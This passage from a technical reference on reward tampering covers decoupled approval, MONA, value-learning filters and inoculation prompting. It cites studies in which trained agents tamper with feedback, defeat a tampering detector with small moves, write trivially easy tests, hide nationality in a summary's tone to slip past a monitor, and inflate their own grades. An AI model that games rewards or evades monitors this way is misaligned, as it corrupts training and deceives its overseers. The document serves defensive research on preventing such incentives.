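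Mechanical checks, such as running a script or comparing a quotation with its source, are most useful where claims have definite answers. A grader has much less to test in creative writing, where the Llama policy did best. Even there, Liu and colleagues found by reading outputs that the policy had stopped writing what users asked for, and a few outputs would have been enough for a person to notice.

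## Can training avoid rewarding influence over the grader?

Grading on a separate machine is meant to keep the policy from influencing its score. Another approach is to accept that some influence will get through and design the training updates so that the policy gains nothing from it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) develops this idea for agents that can alter any feedback they receive.

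### Acting on one choice and learning from another

In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback changes the probability of the action the policy has just taken, so an action that tampers with the feedback can raise its own reward. *Decoupled approval* separates the action the policy takes from the action it learns about. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy draws an action *a* and carries it out.
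2. It independently draws another action *k*, the *query*, from the same probabilities, but doesn't carry it out.
3. A supervisor scores the query by how good it would be in the long run.
4. The update changes the probability of *k* in proportion to this score.

The score arrives after *a* has taken effect, so *a* may have corrupted it. Uesato and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. That scheme also keeps an action from corrupting its own score, but the agent has to wait for the person at every step.

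In one of the paper's examples, the policy chooses between an honest action, which deserves a score of 1, and a tampering action, which deserves a score of 0. Carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score comes next. In standard training, the honest action gets 1 and tampering gets 10. The next table shows the scores under decoupled approval if the policy chooses each action half the time.

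| Action carried out | Score for a query about honesty | Score for a query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Both queries receive the extra 10 points equally often, so the honest action keeps its lead of 1 point.

### Why the corruption cancels

Let π(*k*) be the probability of the query, *δ*(*k*) the score it deserves, and *c*(*a*) the amount that the action adds. The average update is proportional to

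E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*(*a*)) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*(*a*)] · E[∇log π(*k*)]

where E denotes an average and ∇ the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The last term splits into a product because *a* and *k* are independent. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

E[∇log π(*k*)] = Σ π(*k*) · ∇π(*k*) / π(*k*) = ∇ Σ π(*k*) = ∇1 = 0

The average update is therefore the same as without corruption. In standard training, *a* and *k* are the same action, so the product rule doesn't apply and the update favours actions with a high *c*.

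The proof assumes that the supervisor's scores are accurate before any corruption, and that the corruption adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves.

Suppose the tampering action in the example adds 10 points only to queries about tampering, and the policy tampers with probability *p*. Queries about honesty then average 1 point, and queries about tampering average 10*p*. At *p* = 0.5, tampering averages 5 points, so training makes it more common. Below *p* = 0.1, the honest action scores higher. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that decoupling may work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work.

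Tampering can also overwrite scores instead of adding to them, as when an agent installs a test program that passes everything. If tampering sets every score to 10, queries about honesty average (1 − *p*) + 10*p* and queries about tampering average 10*p*. The honest action's lead shrinks to 1 − *p*, so learning slows but still favors the honest action.

Independent draws aren't enough for some algorithms. Uesato and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. The policy changes during training, and queries about tampering are most frequent in the periods when tampering is too, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated scores. Giving larger updates to rarely queried actions corrects this. The honest action had the higher estimated value more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 without it.

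### Experiments in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the agent's feedback. The agent was supposed to collect apples, but could also move the blocks. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, with no added penalty for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
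|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. The approval agents learned from the score for each step alone, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks. They still tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, and decoupling reduced this tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. Penalising detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which often escaped the detector. Each result averages only two training runs.

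### Rewarding each step alone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the idea of learning from each step alone. (MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.) Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step *i* to maximise the total reward from then on:

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *γ* sets the weight of later rewards. MONA maximises only

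*r*ᵢ + *approval*ᵢ

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An action that prepares the ground for later cheating gets no credit when the cheating succeeds. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with causal influence diagrams. Under MONA, no path leads from an action through later states or rewards to the quantity it maximises. A path through the current approval remains, so the policy can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

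In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, which those same tests scored. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its solutions did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better solutions, even though both methods used the same rewards for each step.

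In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan based on the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

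The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as that summary's approval. The policy again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because the frozen model responded to it. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turns out.

This restriction prevents MONA from learning a strategy that works well but looks pointless to the overseer, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. MONA also can't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a solution that hard-codes the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

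A good forecast may also be hard to obtain. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a small grid game from the MONA experiments, in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple learned classifiers, the agent in the best run never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

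### Removing other incentives

A related family of methods changes how the agent values tampering. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge their plans by their current reward function, so they gain nothing by changing it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned this idea into a filter for training data. When an agent has a surprising experience, the method simulates further training with and without it, and scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward. It keeps the experience only if

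*Ĵ*(policy trained with it) ≥ *Ĵ*(policy trained without it)

where *Ĵ* is the estimated return. If *Ĵ* is always within *ε* of the true return, including an accepted experience can make the simulated policy at most 2*ε* worse. In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data without any hacking, and each check requires extra training and simulation. Opryshko and colleagues did not test it on language models.

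*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes rewarding an action only for the effects it has along permitted causal paths. Let *A*(*a*) be the artifact that action *a* produces and *E*(*a*₀) the grader's surroundings after some harmless default action *a*₀. Applied to grading, the policy's reward would be

*S*(*A*(*a*), *E*(*a*₀))

so changes to the surroundings would earn it nothing. The method calculates this in simulation, which requires an accurate causal model. Copying the artifact to an unaltered machine gives much the same result without one.

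For systems that predict instead of acting, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes *consequence-invariant training*. The training objective must not favour one of two equally accurate predictors because of the outcomes its predictions cause. According to *AI Safety* (2026), this removes the predictor's incentive to manipulate people. The requirement applies to training and doesn't guarantee that every trained predictor will be consequence-invariant.

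### Tests with language models

No published study appears to have trained a language model with the separate query used in decoupled approval. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler separation. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. This grade was the reward in one condition, while in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy.

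When the self-grade was the reward on a summarisation task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Models that produced no self-grade and learned from the external measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The gap between self-grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so much of the overconfidence remained without the incentive. On arithmetic and sentiment, where answers are clearly right or wrong, the gap without the incentive was close to zero or negative.

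*Inoculation prompting* keeps the reward for cheating but is meant to limit what the model learns from it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the developer adds text to the training prompts that justifies the unwanted behaviour, so the model associates the behaviour with that text rather than with the task in general. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with such a prompt cheated in nearly every attempt during training, but almost never after the experimenters removed the added sentence.

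*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites findings that the technique gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning, and that similarly worded statements can trigger misaligned behaviour even when they mean the opposite. Inoculation doesn't correct the score either, so an attempt that cheats still gets full marks and teaches the model little about doing the task properly.

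### Which channels could these methods address?

Decoupled approval and MONA fit tampering that affects later feedback, but most of the channels in this reference work differently.

| Influence on the score | Does decoupled approval remove the reward? | Does MONA? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering that raises all later scores equally | Yes, on average | Yes, if the higher scores come in later steps |
| Tampering that helps only similar attempts | Not reliably | Yes, if the higher scores come in later steps |
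| A shared conversation or KV cache | Only if it shifts all ratings equally | Only if the influence comes from an earlier step |
| Persuasion, hidden signals or token splits in the artifact being scored | No | No |

Decoupled approval fails most clearly when an artifact deceives the grader about itself. The artifact is then the query, so the grader's error depends on *k* and doesn't cancel. The same applies to reasoning that the grader reads along with the artifact. In the sum from the start of this reference, decoupling can affect the leak *l* but not the bias *b*.

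A shared conversation or cache is also unlikely to shift all ratings equally. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, self-attribution raised the ratings of failing patches most. In the cache experiments, injected concepts barely changed answers to plain factual questions.

Software tests have to run a query to score it, so the query takes effect and can tamper with its own test. Running each query in a fresh environment would confine any damage to that query's score, but the developer would again be relying on isolation.

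### The cost of feedback on actions not taken

The corruption in decoupled approval cancels only on average, so individual updates can be very noisy. In the two-action example with *p* = 0.5, the average update would take about 880 steps to reach two standard errors from zero, compared with 4 steps without corruption. The supervisor could reduce this noise by scoring several queries, rather than one, after each action. If the corruption adds the same amount to each of these scores, subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, removes it.

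Each score is also harder to give, because the supervisor has to predict what an action would have led to. A person can do this more easily for a short answer than for one command in the middle of a long coding task. Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by using a trained network as the supervisor, and most of their agents ran for roughly 100 million steps. They point to earlier approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those methods didn't require feedback on actions the agent hadn't taken.
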